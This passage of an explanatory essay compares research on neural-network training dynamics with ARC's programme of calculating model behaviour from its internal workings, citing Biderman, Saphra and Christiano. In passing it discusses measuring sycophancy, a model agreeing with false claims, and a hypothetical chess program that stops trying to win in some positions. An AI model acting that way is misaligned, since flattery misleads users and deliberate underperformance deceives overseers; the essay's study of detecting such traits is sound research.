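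Biderman and colleagues also respond to the objection that neural networks are too complex or too random for any theory. They expect theories of training to be approximate and limited to particular areas, but point out that genetics and thermodynamics deal successfully with random processes. Another objection is that safety can't wait for a theory. They concede that short-term fixes are often necessary, and argue only that such fixes won't prevent the next problem.

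For graded properties, this research could show which stage of training raised or lowered a trait, and repeated runs could show how much of the result is due to chance. It would not determine which scale to use. Limited access is a more immediate obstacle. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely share copies of their models from partway through training, and that researchers get to compare several runs of a large model even less often.

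### Calculating behaviour from a network's workings

A mechanistic explanation starts from the computations inside the trained network. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four ways researchers use the word "mechanistic". The narrowest technical use requires a causal claim, while a broader one covers any study of a model's internals.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, sets a particularly demanding standard for explanations. Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), written when he became its executive director again, describes ARC's plan to find mechanistic explanations for how a network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave in new situations, and use those predictions to define a better loss.

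By this standard, an explanation should let someone calculate the result of an experiment from the way the system works. One of Christiano's examples is how often random numbers are prime. The share of numbers near a large number $N$ that are prime is about $1/\ln N$, so a mathematician can estimate, without testing any numbers, that 7.2 per cent of those near a million are prime.

Suppose we generate random mathematics problems from a simple distribution. We can find the success rate of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model from 2026, by running it on them. But Christiano points out that nobody can calculate that rate by analysing how the model works, and that there seems to be no hope of doing so soon. The success rate is a graded property, and we can't derive it from the training objective either. Rewarding correct answers may explain why the rate is high, but not why it is, say, 83 per cent rather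 than 91.

ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he considers less than 50 per cent likely. His hope is that gradient descent, which produced the abilities of today's models, could also produce explanations for them. He gives ARC roughly a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

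Progress so far is on a much smaller scale. In the comments on his post, Christiano says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining its AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. One of these models has only 432 parameters. A reader claims to have calculated its accuracy exactly from the weights, but has not published the code.

ARC's explanations would also differ from what most people expect of an explanation. In Christiano's example of a program that plays chess, a successful explanation would let ARC calculate how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games takes. A person would not learn the rules of chess from it, or read in it that the program had stopped trying to win. If the program did stop trying in certain positions, the calculated chance of winning would be lower there.

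For sycophancy, a calculation like this could give how often a model agrees with false claims, even in situations too rare or dangerous to test. Someone would still have to specify the claims and decide what counts as agreement. Another reader of the post argues more broadly that whether a model serves a person's intentions depends on the person and the circumstances as well as the model, so even a complete account of the model's computations would not be enough to determine it.

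Research on training and ARC's programme would also answer different questions. A mechanistic explanation could give the size of a trait in one trained network, but it wouldn't explain why training produced that size, and work on it couldn't begin until the network existed. Studying the history of training can also correct mistakes about mechanisms. Saphra warns that shutting off a neuron may damage an ability only because the neuron interacts strongly with the rest of the network. If a structure and an ability appear together during training, that is better evidence that they are connected.

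Research on training has the better record so far. It has confirmed some predictions about memorisation, while ARC has not yet explained its smallest test networks to its own satisfaction. A developer who needs to estimate a model's sycophancy this year would do best to measure it throughout training and compare the results with earlier runs. That estimate becomes unreliable if the model later faces situations unlike any in those runs. A calculation from the network's internal workings would be most useful in those situations.
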